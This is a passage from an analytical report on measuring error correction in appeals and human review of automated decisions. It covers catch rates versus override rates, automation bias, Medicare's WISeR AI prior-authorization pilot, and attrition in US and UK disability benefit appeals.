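A researcher can make that adjustment only if the patients who had biopsies resemble those with the same scan result who did not. A similar assumption is hard to justify for appeals, because people choose whether to contest a decision and may know things that are not in the file. The researcher therefore has to get the missing numbers by re-examining a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody contested. In System B, a sample of 1,000 decisions would contain about 100 wrong ones, and the records should show that the channel corrected about 54 of them. The margin of error on that share would be roughly ten percentage points either way.

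### Remaining errors and false reversals

The remaining error rate describes the people whom the channel failed:

Remaining error rate = wrong adverse decisions still in force ÷ all original adverse decisions = e × (1 − correction share)

This comes to 9.1% for System A, 4.6% for B and 2.8% for C. It is better than the correction share for comparing organisations, because an organisation that makes few mistakes and corrects half of them may leave fewer people with a wrong decision than one that makes many and corrects most.

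System C scores best on this measure. It corrects 7,200 wrongful refusals, but it also overturns 7,200 correct refusals, which become wrongful grants. With the 2,800 errors it leaves in place, that makes 10,000 wrong outcomes, as many as before anyone appealed. System B ends with 4,960 wrong outcomes and System A with 9,160.

Moving from B to C corrects 1,800 more wrong decisions but also reverses 6,840 more right ones. Leaving aside the cost of the reviews, C is better than B only if a wrongful refusal does at least 3.8 times as much harm as a wrongful grant. That is plausible when the decision is about a benefit somebody needs to buy food, but much less plausible when a platform is deciding whether to restore posts that threaten people. The ratio also assumes that each mistake does the average harm for its kind. Mashaw's argument about severity applies here, because the 7,200 false reversals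 may do little harm if most of the decisions reversed were borderline.

Two figures for false reversals are easy to confuse. The first, q, is the share of right decisions that reviewers wrongly reverse, and it is 30% in all three systems. The second is the share of reversals that are false, which is 6.25% in A and B but 50% in C, because C's reviewers see many more right decisions. An organisation could therefore find that half its reversals are false even though its reviewers have become no worse.

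Agarwal and colleagues recommend estimating the share of reversals that are false by deciding a sample of granted appeals again under the original standard. The reviewers should not know the outcome of the appeal. Agarwal and colleagues count a reversal as genuine only if the second reviewer had the same evidence and applied the same policy, which excludes goodwill gestures and reversals based on new documents. This definition suits a test of the first decision but not of the final outcome, because a reversal based on new evidence can properly correct the outcome.

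Sampling granted appeals gives the number of false reversals but not q. To calculate q, the organisation also has to re-examine refused appeals to find out how many right decisions the reviewers saw in total.

### Delay-weighted harm

The correction share gives the same credit for a benefit restored in two months as for one restored in two years. Weighting by time removes this defect:

Delay-weighted harm = Σ (loss per month × months until repair), over all wrong adverse decisions

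The count of months should start when the wrong decision takes effect and stop when the person gets the money or the account back, which may be well after the ruling. If nobody ever corrects the decision, the count runs to a fixed cut-off.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* the Court called the possible length of a wrongful deprivation an important factor. At the time, the median reconsideration took two months, but someone who needed a hearing waited more than a year after losing benefits. Suppose System B takes two months to correct an error and System C takes twelve. A person loses one month's benefit for each month of waiting, up to a cut-off at 24 months. With no correction at all, the total loss would be 240,000 months of benefit. Under B, the 5,400 corrected cases account for 10,800 lost months and the 4,600 uncorrected ones for 110,400, a total of 121,200. C corrects 7,200 cases, more than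 B, but prevents less harm because its total is 153,600 lost months.

The result depends on the cut-off. If the cut-off is later than 42 months, C does better, because B's uncorrected cases keep adding to its total. An evaluator should choose the cut-off before seeing the data, perhaps using the usual duration of the benefit, and also report the result for a second cut-off.

The size of the loss per month is also a matter of judgment. Claimants who won were entitled to full back payment, so the Court treated their interest as one in uninterrupted income, but it thought a wrongful cut-off might still cause significant hardship. Where back pay follows, an evaluator could count a month without income as a loss smaller than the missed payment but greater than zero. An agency can prevent much of this loss by continuing to pay during an appeal or by delaying collection of a disputed debt.

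### What a correction costs

Appeals can find errors without a reviewer having to examine every case. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argued that losing parties have information about which decisions are mistaken, and that letting them start the process uses this information. The argument requires c_w to be well above c_r. People with wrong decisions are 45 times as likely to reach a reviewer as people with right ones in Systems A and B, but only three times as likely in System C.

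The difference affects the price:

Cost per corrected error = total cost of the channel ÷ wrong decisions put right

If every review costs $500, the cost per corrected error is $667 for both A and B and $2,222 for C. These averages understate the cost of the last corrections. Going from B to C takes 24,800 extra reviews to correct 1,800 more errors, or about $6,900 per error. The total should include appellants' time and legal fees. Otherwise, an agency could lower its figure by shifting work to appellants.

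System A shows that a channel can have a low cost per correction and still be inadequate. Net benefit is a better guide to whether a channel should be expanded. Shavell (2009), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, defines it as the expected social benefit of reversals minus everyone's costs. In his numerical example, a reversal is worth $250,000 and a full appeal costs $100,000, so an appeal with less than a 40% chance of success costs more than it is worth. He then adds a $20,000 preliminary review, which reveals that the chance of reversal is either 10% or 90%. These numbers imply that the preliminary review is worth using when the chance of reversal before it is between about 23% and 69%. Above that range, it is better to go straight to a full appeal.

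Shavell assumes that reversals are beneficial because they tend to correct errors. That works tolerably for System B, where about 94% of them do. In System C it would count 7,200 false reversals as gains. A safer calculation separates the two:

Net benefit = (errors corrected × benefit of each) − (false reversals × harm of each) − cost of the channel

### Following a cohort of decisions

All these measures must count errors and corrections from the same set of decisions. This set, called a cohort, contains the decisions made in one period and is followed until all challenges to them are over. Agarwal and colleagues insist on this method, which counts reversals of the cohort's decisions whenever they happen and counts each decision at most once.

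Many organisations instead divide the reversals recorded in a year by the decisions made in that year. Suppose System B's reversals all arrive a year late, and the agency's adverse decisions fall from 100,000 in the first year to 50,000 in the second. In the second year, the agency records 5,760 reversals of first-year decisions and makes 50,000 new decisions. Reversals per decision appear to have doubled, from 5.76% to 11.52%, although people appeal and reviewers decide exactly as before. If the number of decisions were growing, the rate would appear to fall, and the agency might mistake this for an improvement.

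UK asylum figures show how easily the two methods get mixed. *Asylum in the UK* (Jorgensen and Walsh, 2026) uses decisions made in a calendar year for the success rate at first decision, but cohorts of applications for the success rate after appeals. In 2025 the Home Office granted 87% of the Eritrean claims it decided. Among Eritreans who had applied between 2020 and 2024, 94% obtained protection once appeals were counted. Jorgensen and Walsh warn that the seven-point gap is due partly to appeals and partly to changes in grant rates over time, because the two figures describe different applicants.

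Recent cohorts are difficult to use because some of their cases are still undecided. The Social Security Administration's *Annual Statistical Report on the Social Security Disability Insurance Program, 2024* follows disabled workers' claims by year of filing, using data up to mid-2024.

| Year of filing | Awarded at a hearing or above | Still pending |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | 7.9% | 0.2% |
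| 2020 | 7.6% | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| 2022 | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| 2023 | 0.3% | 11.2% |

The two-point fall between 2014 and 2020 is real, since hardly any of those claims were still open. The apparent sharp drop after 2021 occurs mostly because many claims are still waiting for a decision. For 2023, the figures show only that hearings will eventually award benefits in somewhere between 0.3% and 11.5% of claims.

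Leaving out the pending cases does not solve this, because cases that finish early differ from those that finish late. According to Jorgensen and Walsh, the Home Office has generally refused asylum claims faster than it has granted them, so the finished cases in a recent cohort will usually include too many refusals. In System B, suppose reviewers have decided half of the 6,000 challenges to wrong decisions and reversed 2,700. Counting the undecided challenges as failures gives a correction share of 27%, and leaving them out gives 39%, but the true figure will be 54%. Until nearly all the challenges are over, the defensible course is to report a range, here from 27% to 57%.

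If a person withdraws an appeal against a wrong decision, the decision stands, so it has to stay in the denominator as uncorrected. This differs from how the UK cohort figures treat withdrawn applications, which they exclude because nobody decided them.

### Unequal correction and prevented errors

A single correction share can hide large differences between groups. System B's 54% could be the average for two equally large groups, one that challenges 90% of the wrong decisions it receives and one that challenges 30%. Their correction shares would be 81% and 27%.

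*Fairness Drift* (2026) found a similar pattern in algorithmic property-tax assessments, where both the likelihood of an appeal and the reduction obtained rise steeply with the value of the home. A reduction does not prove that the assessment was wrong, so these figures do not measure the share of wrong assessments that were corrected. The records are also incomplete, which is a common problem. The assessor's file lists only appeals made to the assessor, and each year about 4% of properties with no such appeal get a reduction from a separate Board of Review. An evaluator who used only the assessor's file would count those owners as people who never complained.

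Groups can also differ in how often the initial decision is wrong. In *Disability Insurance*, Low and Pistaferri (2025) matched survey answers to official records and estimated that the US disability insurance programme is 12.8 percentage points more likely to reject women with a work disability than comparable men. If the same share of wrongful rejections were corrected for both groups, a larger share of these women would still be wrongly rejected, so the remaining error rate should also be broken down by group.

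The formulas also treat the number of wrong decisions as fixed, but a channel may change it. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argued that the threat of appeal makes adjudicators decide better, and that this benefit costs little when their better decisions prevent appeals from being brought. If System B's existence had cut wrong decisions from 10,000 to 8,000, its correction share would still be 54%, but 3,680 people would be left with a wrong decision instead of 4,600. Officials might instead take less care if they expected someone else to catch their mistakes.

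Estimating how many wrong decisions a review channel prevents requires comparing similar decisions made with and without it. Evidence from tennis suggests that this effect is hard to measure. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) compared line calls made with and without a system that let players challenge a call and have technology settle it. On balls landing within 100 mm of the line, officials' initial error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, but the standard error was 0.8 points, so the difference could be due to chance. After a call was reversed, officials' close calls shifted in the direction that would avoid repeating the same type of mistake.

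### Data and limits of each measure

| Measure | Data needed | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate | Reviewed challenges and their outcomes | How many wrong decisions nobody challenged; whether the reversals were right |
| Correction share | A random sample of a cohort's adverse decisions, judged by a reference standard and linked to challenges, reversals and repairs | Right decisions undone; errors prevented; delay |
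| Remaining error rate | The same sample | Whether a low figure comes from good first decisions or good correction; right decisions undone |
| False reversals | A blind re-examination of granted appeals, plus refused appeals to estimate q | Wrong decisions that never reached a reviewer |
| Delay-weighted harm | The sample, dates of effect and repair, an estimate of monthly loss and a cut-off | Harm that does not grow with time, such as a lost home |
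| Cost per corrected error | Spending by the organisation and by appellants, and the number of wrong decisions put right | How many errors remain; the harm from false reversals |

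## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

An organisation can have staff check the software's outputs before they take effect, rather than wait for people to contest its decisions. If staff check every output, the correction share depends on the catch rate, which is the share of wrong machine outputs that a human reviewer changes.

### Checking before and after a decision goes out

A reviewer who checks outputs in advance has a harder job than one who hears challenges. In System B from the previous section, one in ten adverse decisions was wrong, but five in six of those that reached a reviewer were wrong. A reviewer of challenges therefore expects to find mistakes, while someone checking every output has to stay alert through long runs of correct ones. The EDPS warns that operators become less vigilant when failures are rare.

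The two reviewers also have different information. A person who contests a decision usually explains what is wrong with it and may send new documents. The earlier reviewer often has only the file the software used and the software's answer. If the decisive medical report is missing from that file, even an attentive reviewer will approve the mistake.

For both reasons, a high catch rate on appeal is no evidence that the earlier check works, and an evaluator should measure the two separately.

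### Why the override rate misleads

Organisations can easily count how often staff change the software's output, because the case-handling system logs it. This is the override rate. To see what it leaves out, sort the outputs that a reviewer sees into four groups:

| | Output was wrong | Output was right |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer changes it | a (error caught) | b (wrongful override) |
| Reviewer leaves it | c (error missed) | d (right output kept) |

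The three rates are then:

Override rate = (a + b) ÷ (a + b + c + d)

Catch rate = a ÷ (a + c)

Wrongful override rate = b ÷ (b + d)

Suppose software decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. A careful reviewer changes 90 of the wrong decisions and 10 of the right ones. A careless reviewer also changes 100 decisions, by changing every tenth one without reading the file.

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
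|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs changed (a) | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Right outputs changed (b) | 10 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |
| Wrongful override rate | 1.1% | 10% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 20 | 180 |

The override rates are identical, yet the careless reviewer leaves more wrong decisions than the software made. (The example assumes a yes-or-no decision. With more than two possible answers, a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another, and such a change should not count as a catch.)

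The override rate also depends on the quality of the software. If the software improved until only 2% of its outputs were wrong, the careful reviewer's override rate would fall from 10% to about 3%, even though the reviewer worked the same way. A manager can't tell from a falling override rate alone whether the software has improved or the staff have stopped checking.

The override rate does set a ceiling on the catch rate, provided somebody knows the software's error rate from another source:

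Catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ share of outputs that are wrong

Spanish police use an algorithm called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. The EDPS cites an external audit which found that officers followed the algorithm's recommendations in 95% of cases and overrode them in the other 5%. If 5% of the recommendations were wrong, the officers could have caught every error, but if 20% were wrong, they caught at most a quarter.

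The accuracy of the final decisions is also a poor guide to the reviewer's contribution. If the software is right 95% of the time and the reviewer changes nothing, the final decisions are 95% accurate but the catch rate is zero.

Review can even make good software worse. It reduces the number of wrong decisions only if a is larger than b, which means that

catch rate ÷ wrongful override rate > right outputs ÷ wrong outputs

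The careful reviewer is 81 times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one. When one output in ten is wrong, this ratio only has to exceed 9 for review to remove more errors than it adds. When one in a hundred is wrong, it has to exceed 99, and the same reviewer would fix 90 errors in 10,000 outputs but introduce 110 new ones. The review might still be worthwhile if the errors it fixes do much more harm than the ones it creates. Otherwise, the organisation would do better to send reviewers only the kinds of case the software often gets wrong.

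### Ways to measure the catch rate

The most direct method is to plant known errors. The EDPS gives the example of Threat Image Projection, which inserts realistic images of fictional threats into X-ray screening at unpredictable intervals and tells screeners at once whether they spotted or missed one. A benefits agency could similarly take old claims that an independent panel has found valid and put them back in the queue with a machine recommendation to refuse. If reviewers correct 80 of 100 planted errors, their catch rate is 80%, give or take about eight percentage points. The agency would also need to plant correct recommendations to measure wrongful overrides, and to remove every test case before it led to a letter or a payment.

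A panel can plant only the kinds of error it knows about, so the test gives little evidence of whether reviewers catch unfamiliar ones. Planting also makes errors more common, which may make reviewers look harder. If 1% of real outputs are wrong, adding one planted error per hundred files roughly doubles the number of errors reviewers encounter. The measured catch rate is therefore probably somewhat higher than it would be without the test, although keeping reviewers alert is also a good reason to continue planting errors.

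Blind re-review of a random sample uses real errors instead. Second reviewers decide each sampled case again without seeing the software's output or the first reviewer's decision. The sample must include outputs that the first reviewer left unchanged, because those contain all the missed errors. Suppose reviewers saw 10,000 outputs and changed 500. The agency then re-examines 200 of the changed outputs and 400 of the 9,500 unchanged ones.

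- Of the 200 changed outputs, 160 had been wrong. Scaled up, reviewers caught 400 errors and made 100 wrongful overrides.
- Of the 400 unchanged outputs, 12 were wrong. Scaled up, reviewers missed 285 errors.
- The catch rate is 400 ÷ 685, or 58%, and the wrongful override rate is 100 ÷ 9,315, or 1.1%.

The estimate depends heavily on those 12 cases. Sampling error in them alone means the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 71%. If the second reviewers misjudge just 2% of cases, most of the 12 apparent errors are probably their own mistakes, and the catch rate rises to about 80%. It is therefore worth having a third person check every unchanged output that the second reviewer disagrees with.

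The EDPS suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. This finds more errors for the same effort, but the evaluator then has to weight the results to represent the full caseload. The EDPS also points out that sampling is retrospective, so the harm may already have happened before anyone finds the error.

Random assignment of cases can reveal poor reviewing even when nobody has settled the right answers. Suppose two reviewers get large random batches from the same queue, and one overrides 2% of outputs while the other overrides 12%. Both batches contain the same share of wrong outputs, so whatever that share is, the two reviewers' rates of wrong final decisions must add up to at least ten percentage points. The comparison doesn't show which reviewer is worse, and it doesn't detect shared failings, because two reviewers with the same override rate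 may both miss most errors.

An organisation can also randomise whether reviewers see the machine's output. This measures automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and overlook evidence against it. Suppose reviewers decide 85% of cases correctly when working alone, 95% when they see a right recommendation, and 55% when they see a wrong one. Their catch rate is then 55%, and seeing the recommendation accounts for 30 of the 45 percentage points they miss. Since a right recommendation adds 10 points and a wrong one removes 30, showing recommendations improves decisions overall only if fewer than a quarter of them are wrong.

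In a cheaper version of the test, reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the AI's output, and the evaluator counts how often they switch from right to wrong and from wrong to right. The EDPS notes that some AI-assisted radiology already works in this order because it can reduce automation bias. But working this way takes more of the reviewer's time, which removes some of the saving the software was supposed to bring.

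### Experiments on reviewers

The EDPS summarises an experiment published in 2025 by Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which 1,400 professionals made recruitment and lending decisions. Some participants saw an AI system's recommendations and others did not. One of the two systems used was designed to mitigate bias and the other was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether the company had stated those interests or only implied them.

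This result is discouraging for any organisation that relies on staff to notice discrimination. Reviewers are useful only if they treat good and bad outputs differently, and the professionals in this test did not. But the result doesn't translate directly into a catch rate, because a system can be biased across many applicants without any single recommendation being obviously wrong. A reviewer who sees one file at a time may then have nothing to catch. The same professionals might do much better with an error visible in a single file, such as a misread payslip.

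In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. Later studies found that expertise only partly protects reviewers against the machine's errors. In a 2023 study that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy declined significantly at every level of experience when the suggestions were wrong.

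### Authority, information, time and workload

The EDPS uses four conditions that Sterz and colleagues (2024) consider necessary for effective oversight. The system must give reviewers a way to override it. Reviewers must have the information they need to evaluate its output. They must have agency, meaning they can override the system in practice when they should. And they must have "fitting intentions", a real commitment to preventing harm to the people affected. An organisation that meets all four conditions still has to measure the catch rate to know whether its reviewers find errors.

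Most of the evidence on authority comes from case histories. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the formal power to change the category, but according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Because these obstacles occurred together, the case can't show which mattered most.

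Reviewers' authority to correct outputs is easy to measure by comparing the changes they propose with the changes that take effect. If reviewers identify 80 of 100 wrong outputs and managers cancel 30 of those corrections, the effective catch rate is 50%. This comparison would have shown how often managers refused to let examiners overrule MiDAS under the procedure that Michigan's consultants proposed.

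The evidence favours giving reviewers more than an explanation of the output. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for hypothetical patients. They chose less accurately when the machine's recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation. A plausible summary can apparently make a mistake more persuasive. Reviewers therefore need the underlying record to check whether the explanation is true. They also need a way to judge the case independently of the software, which Michigan's staff lacked when they applied the same logic trees as MiDAS.

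Whether reviewers have enough time is harder to assess. The EDPS cites a 2017 study by Cummings, which drew mainly on aviation and found that time pressure can make automation bias worse. It gives no figure for how many minutes a benefit claim or an insurance request needs. An organisation could test whether more time helps by randomly giving some reviewers a lighter load, planting the same errors in both groups' queues and comparing the catch rates. Logs of time per case are useful mainly for identifying reviews that were too short, such as 40 seconds on a 200-page medical file, because a reviewer can leave a file open for 20 minutes without reading it.

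Performance targets can make the problem worse by rewarding speed. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared people's reported income with tax records. Staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review. The EDPS attributes this partly to targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

Adding a second reviewer is a common remedy, which the EDPS calls the "four-eyes principle". If each of two reviewers independently catches 60% of errors and either can change the output, together they catch 84%. Wrongful overrides also add up, so if each reviewer's rate is 2%, their combined rate is about 4%. The gain will be smaller if the second reviewer defers to the first one's decision, or if both miss the same difficult cases.

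### The WISeR pilot in US Medicare

Medicare, the US federal health insurance for people who are over 65 or disabled, is now testing clinician review on a large scale. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required prior authorization, meaning approval before treatment. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, began a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It requires reviews for selected services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, such as spinal steroid injections, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. According to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), about 207,500 people in those states received at least one of the selected services in 2024.

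Each state in the WISeR model has its own technology company, which uses AI to help review requests. DLA Piper's *CMS launches WISeR Model* (2026), a law firm's guide for doctors and hospitals, explains that providers can ask for approval in advance or treat the patient and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. A licensed clinician has to review every refusal, which protects patients from being wrongly refused. The rules do not require this review for approvals, so it does not stop wrongful ones.

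#### The Texas figures

The most informative published numbers come from Texas, where the company is Cohere Health. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that about 62% of requests were approved on first submission, rising to 84% after physician review. Several other accounts repeat these percentages, but they trace back to the same *Washington Post* reporting, so they don't confirm each other. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cautions that the percentages cover a limited period in one state.

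Taken at face value, the figures mean that 38 of every 100 requests did not get through the first stage. Those went to physicians, who approved 22 (58%) and refused 16. This strongly suggests that the physicians were not simply signing whatever the software proposed.

These figures still don't give a catch rate, meaning the share of wrongly held requests that the physicians approved. If all 22 approvals were right and x of the 16 refusals were wrong, the catch rate is 22 ÷ (22 + x). That ranges from 58%, if all 16 refusals were wrong, to 100%, if none were. It would be lower if some of the 22 approvals were mistakes. The physicians also may not have been overriding the software. If it approves the clear cases and passes the rest on without recommending refusal, a physician's approval is just the second step of an ordinary procedure.

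Critics compare the 84% approval rate with rates in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) reports that a lawsuit over WISeR's records cites a national Medicare Advantage rate of 92%. This comparison is weak evidence of wrongful refusals, because CMS chose the WISeR services because it considered them prone to waste. If it chose well, their approval rate should be lower.

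#### Who pays the reviewers

CMS pays the companies a share of the spending that their reviews avert, up to 20% according to *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026). A refusal that keeps Medicare from paying for a $1,000 service could earn a company up to $200. The company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. CMS also lowers payments to companies with poor quality scores, which reflect the timeliness and accuracy of their decisions. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued for the programme's records, found that low scores reduce payments by only 5–10%, or $10 to $20 of that $200.

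CMS disputes that this encourages refusals. DLA Piper reports that CMS believes the companies have an incentive to get decisions right the first time, and that it can cut their payments or remove them from the pilot if it finds deficiencies. But the clinicians who review the refusals work for a company that gains from them. Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals tend to favour their employer's interests, even unstated ones, which is a reason to measure these clinicians' catch rate rather than assume it. According to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026), EFF has also questioned whether the clinicians have enough time and authority to override the software, while CMS maintains that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay.

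EFF asked the government for any tests of the companies' technology for accuracy, bias or hallucinations. EFF's list of the documents released so far includes contracts, status reports and a guide to CMS's audits and quality metrics, but no such tests. The number of refusals is also unclear. EFF reported that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, whereas Terzo, using the same release of records, gives 5,944 for two companies.

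CMS could settle much of this with the methods described above. It could plant requests that plainly meet the coverage rules but are marked for refusal, and count how many the clinicians approve. It could also have doctors with no connection to the companies re-decide a random sample of refusals.

#### The first months and the legal position

Much of what is known about the pilot's first months concerns delays. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. Zyter had sent no decision letters in Arizona. Innovaccer missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal in Ohio. Genzeon accepted full responsibility, and Zyter said its technical problems had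 not affected clinical review.

CMS questioned the refusals themselves only in its letter to Virtix Health, the company in Washington State, whose "denial patterns" it said raised questions about whether the company was following the programme's guidance. In Ohio, by contrast, Innovaccer warned CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready, according to EFF. Any early approval rate from Ohio would therefore not show how carefully anyone reviewed the requests.

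The pilot's legal position is unsettled. On 12 May 2026 the GAO concluded that WISeR counts as a rule, which CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. Hanson reports that the GAO also found that the document launching WISeR effectively transferred authority over some payment decisions to the companies. Democrats then tried to repeal the pilot, but in July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up their resolution. In June, a House committee had approved a spending bill that would have cut off WISeR's funding. That bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running and expires on 11 December 2026. Unless Congress intervenes, the pilot will continue until the end of 2031.

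#### After a clinician signs a refusal

A patient whose request is wrongly refused cannot appeal immediately. DLA Piper explains that an appeal is possible only after the doctor has performed the service and submitted a claim. The doctor therefore has to provide the treatment knowing that Medicare may not pay for it. The other option is to resubmit the request.

Senator Maria Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report critical of the WISeR pilot, describes the case of Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman in Washington State. His neurosurgeon recommended a steroid injection for severe back pain in February 2026, but WISeR's reviewers refused the request on 4 March. Edgerly couldn't drive or leave the house, and he cancelled an anniversary cruise with his wife. He offered to pay for the injection himself, but the provider would not agree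 to this while it contested the refusal. Approval came on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request.

Cantwell calls the provider's challenge an appeal, but it was more likely a resubmission, since Edgerly had not yet had the injection. CMS withholds a company's payment for refusing a request that the company later approves on resubmission, so the company would have gained nothing from the delay. But a count of successful appeals would leave out Edgerly and everyone else whose doctor got a refusal reversed by resubmitting the request.

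## Why few people challenge wrong decisions

A wrong decision that gets past the human check usually stays in force unless the person affected contests it, and many people don't. Attrition is the loss of people at each step between an adverse decision and a final review. It determines c_w, the share of wrong decisions that reviewers see. Attrition saves everyone time if the people who drop out mostly had correct decisions, but if many of them had wrong ones, even an excellent appeal body will correct few errors.

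### The attrition funnel

Someone who receives a wrong decision has to get through six steps to obtain a first review, and a seventh to obtain another.

| Step | How to measure the share of people who get through |
|---|---|
| Notice received | Delivery records, and logs of whether people opened an online message |
| Reason understood | Ask a random sample of recipients to explain the decision in their own words |
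| Right known | Ask the same people whether and how they could contest it |
| Deadline met | Count requests that arrived on time, late or not at all |
| Evidence obtained | Check whether people got the records they needed before the review |
| First review finished | Case records, including withdrawals and dismissals |
| Second review sought | Case records |

Each share counts only people who completed the step before, so the shares multiply, as in the formula for the correction share. If 90% of people complete each of the first six steps, 53% get a first review. At 80% per step, 26% do. A channel can therefore lose most people even when most of those who reach each step complete it.

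Organisations routinely record the last steps of a challenge but seldom the early ones. Their files can't be used to tell a person who never opened the letter from one who read it and agreed. The official data for two large benefit systems, both of which rely on human officials, therefore start at the first request for a review.

### Social Security disability: from denial to hearing

The SSA runs two disability programmes. Disability insurance covers disabled people who have worked and paid contributions for long enough, and Supplemental Security Income (SSI) covers those with low incomes and few assets. Both use the appeal stages described earlier, a reconsideration and then a hearing before a judge.

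The Social Security Administration's *SSI Annual Statistical Report, 2025* follows claims by year of filing. Fewer than 1% of the claims from 2021 were still undecided in mid-2025. The flow in the table is calculated from the report's counts and, for disability insurance, from the agency's equivalent figures for 2020 claims. The table covers only refusals on medical grounds.

| | SSI, adults | SSI, children | Disability insurance, workers |
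|---|---|---|---|
| Initial denials | 605,628 | 118,154 | 780,555 |
| Share of denials that reached reconsideration | 48% | 24% | 52% |
| Share granted at reconsideration | 14% | 23% | 13% |
| Share of second refusals that reached a hearing or above | 70% | 34% | 76% |
| Share granted at a hearing or above | 48% | 38% | 53% |
| Share of all initial denials reversed | 21% | 8% | 25% |

(People who applied to both programmes count in both.)

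Out of every 100 adults refused Supplemental Security Income (SSI), 52 never reached reconsideration, the first stage of appeal. Another 12 lost at reconsideration and stopped. Only 29 got a hearing decision, and about half of those won. More people drop out before anyone has looked at their case again than at any later stage, and most of those who lose at reconsideration continue.

The first figure depends on what counts as a denial. In SSA's *Single-Year Tables Consistent With the 2025 SSI Annual Report*, adults appealed 39% of initial denials of 2021 claims, rather than 48%. The number of appeals is almost identical in the two sources, but the tables include about 138,000 more denials, probably those made on non-medical grounds such as excess income. In these tables, the appeal rate has stayed between 38% and 46% since 1988.

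Some attrition at the later steps is hidden too. When the SSA dismisses a hearing request because it came late or the claimant failed to appear, its tables count the case as a denial. Some people who appear to have lost on the merits therefore missed a deadline or their hearing.

Officials or judges found roughly 393,000 adults from the 2021 SSI cohort disabled, but the SSA later refused to pay about 73,000 of them for non-medical reasons.

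### UK disability benefits: from reconsideration to tribunal

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps people in England and Wales with the extra costs of a long-term disability. An official at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) decides each claim, usually after a health professional has assessed the claimant. Anyone who disagrees must ask the DWP for a "mandatory reconsideration" before they can go to an independent tribunal.

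The newest figures, in DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), cover 3.6 million initial decisions that followed an assessment between January 2021 and December 2025. Per 1,000 decisions, they work out roughly as follows:

- 460 claimants received no award.
- 200 claimants asked for a reconsideration, and the DWP changed about 32 of those decisions.
- 67 lodged an appeal.
- The DWP gave way in 13 of those appeals before the hearing. The official term is a "lapsed" appeal.
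- The tribunal overturned about 30 decisions, or 65% of those it heard.

Some people who asked for a reconsideration already had an award and wanted a higher one, so claimants contested at most 43% of outright refusals. The later counts will rise a little because some recent cases are still open.

About 100 people in every 1,000 went through a reconsideration, got no change and did not appeal. Nearly two-thirds of those who did appeal won, counting cases the DWP conceded. If the people who stopped had appealed and won half as often, appeals would have changed about 30 more decisions, roughly as many as reconsideration did.

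The DWP's concessions make this loss more troubling. When a claimant appeals after a review of an existing award, the DWP concedes before the hearing in 45% of cases, even though it has already reconsidered the decision once. Claimants who accept the result of that reconsideration don't get this further review.

The official funnel also leaves out decisions made before an assessment, such as automatic refusals of people who did not return a form on time. About one new claim in six over the past five years ended without an assessment, through a refusal, a missed appointment or a withdrawal. People who struggle with forms and appointments are likely to struggle with appeals too, so the funnel probably understates how many people drop out.

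### What happens when a review stage disappears

The estimate of 30 extra reversals assumes people who stop have cases worth bringing. A change in the American system can help test this. From October 1999, claimants in ten states, which handled 20–25% of disability claims, could take an initial denial straight to a hearing. The SSA restored the reconsideration stage there during 2019 and 2020. SSA's *2026 Annual Report of the SSI Program* (2026) describes the change without estimating its effect, but the national totals for adult SSI claims allow a rough comparison.

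| Year of filing | Reconsideration in the ten states | Denials appealed | Denials that reached a hearing | Denials reversed at any stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Yes | 43.2% | 25.9% | 20.6% |
| 2000 | No | 42.7% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| 2017 | No | 40.9% | 29.8% | 13.7% |
| 2020 | Yes | 39.5% | 26.0% | 13.2% |

The extra stage clearly kept people from reaching hearings. The share of denials that reached a hearing rose by about three percentage points when the stage was removed in the ten states, and fell by almost four when it returned. The share of people who appealed at all changed much less.

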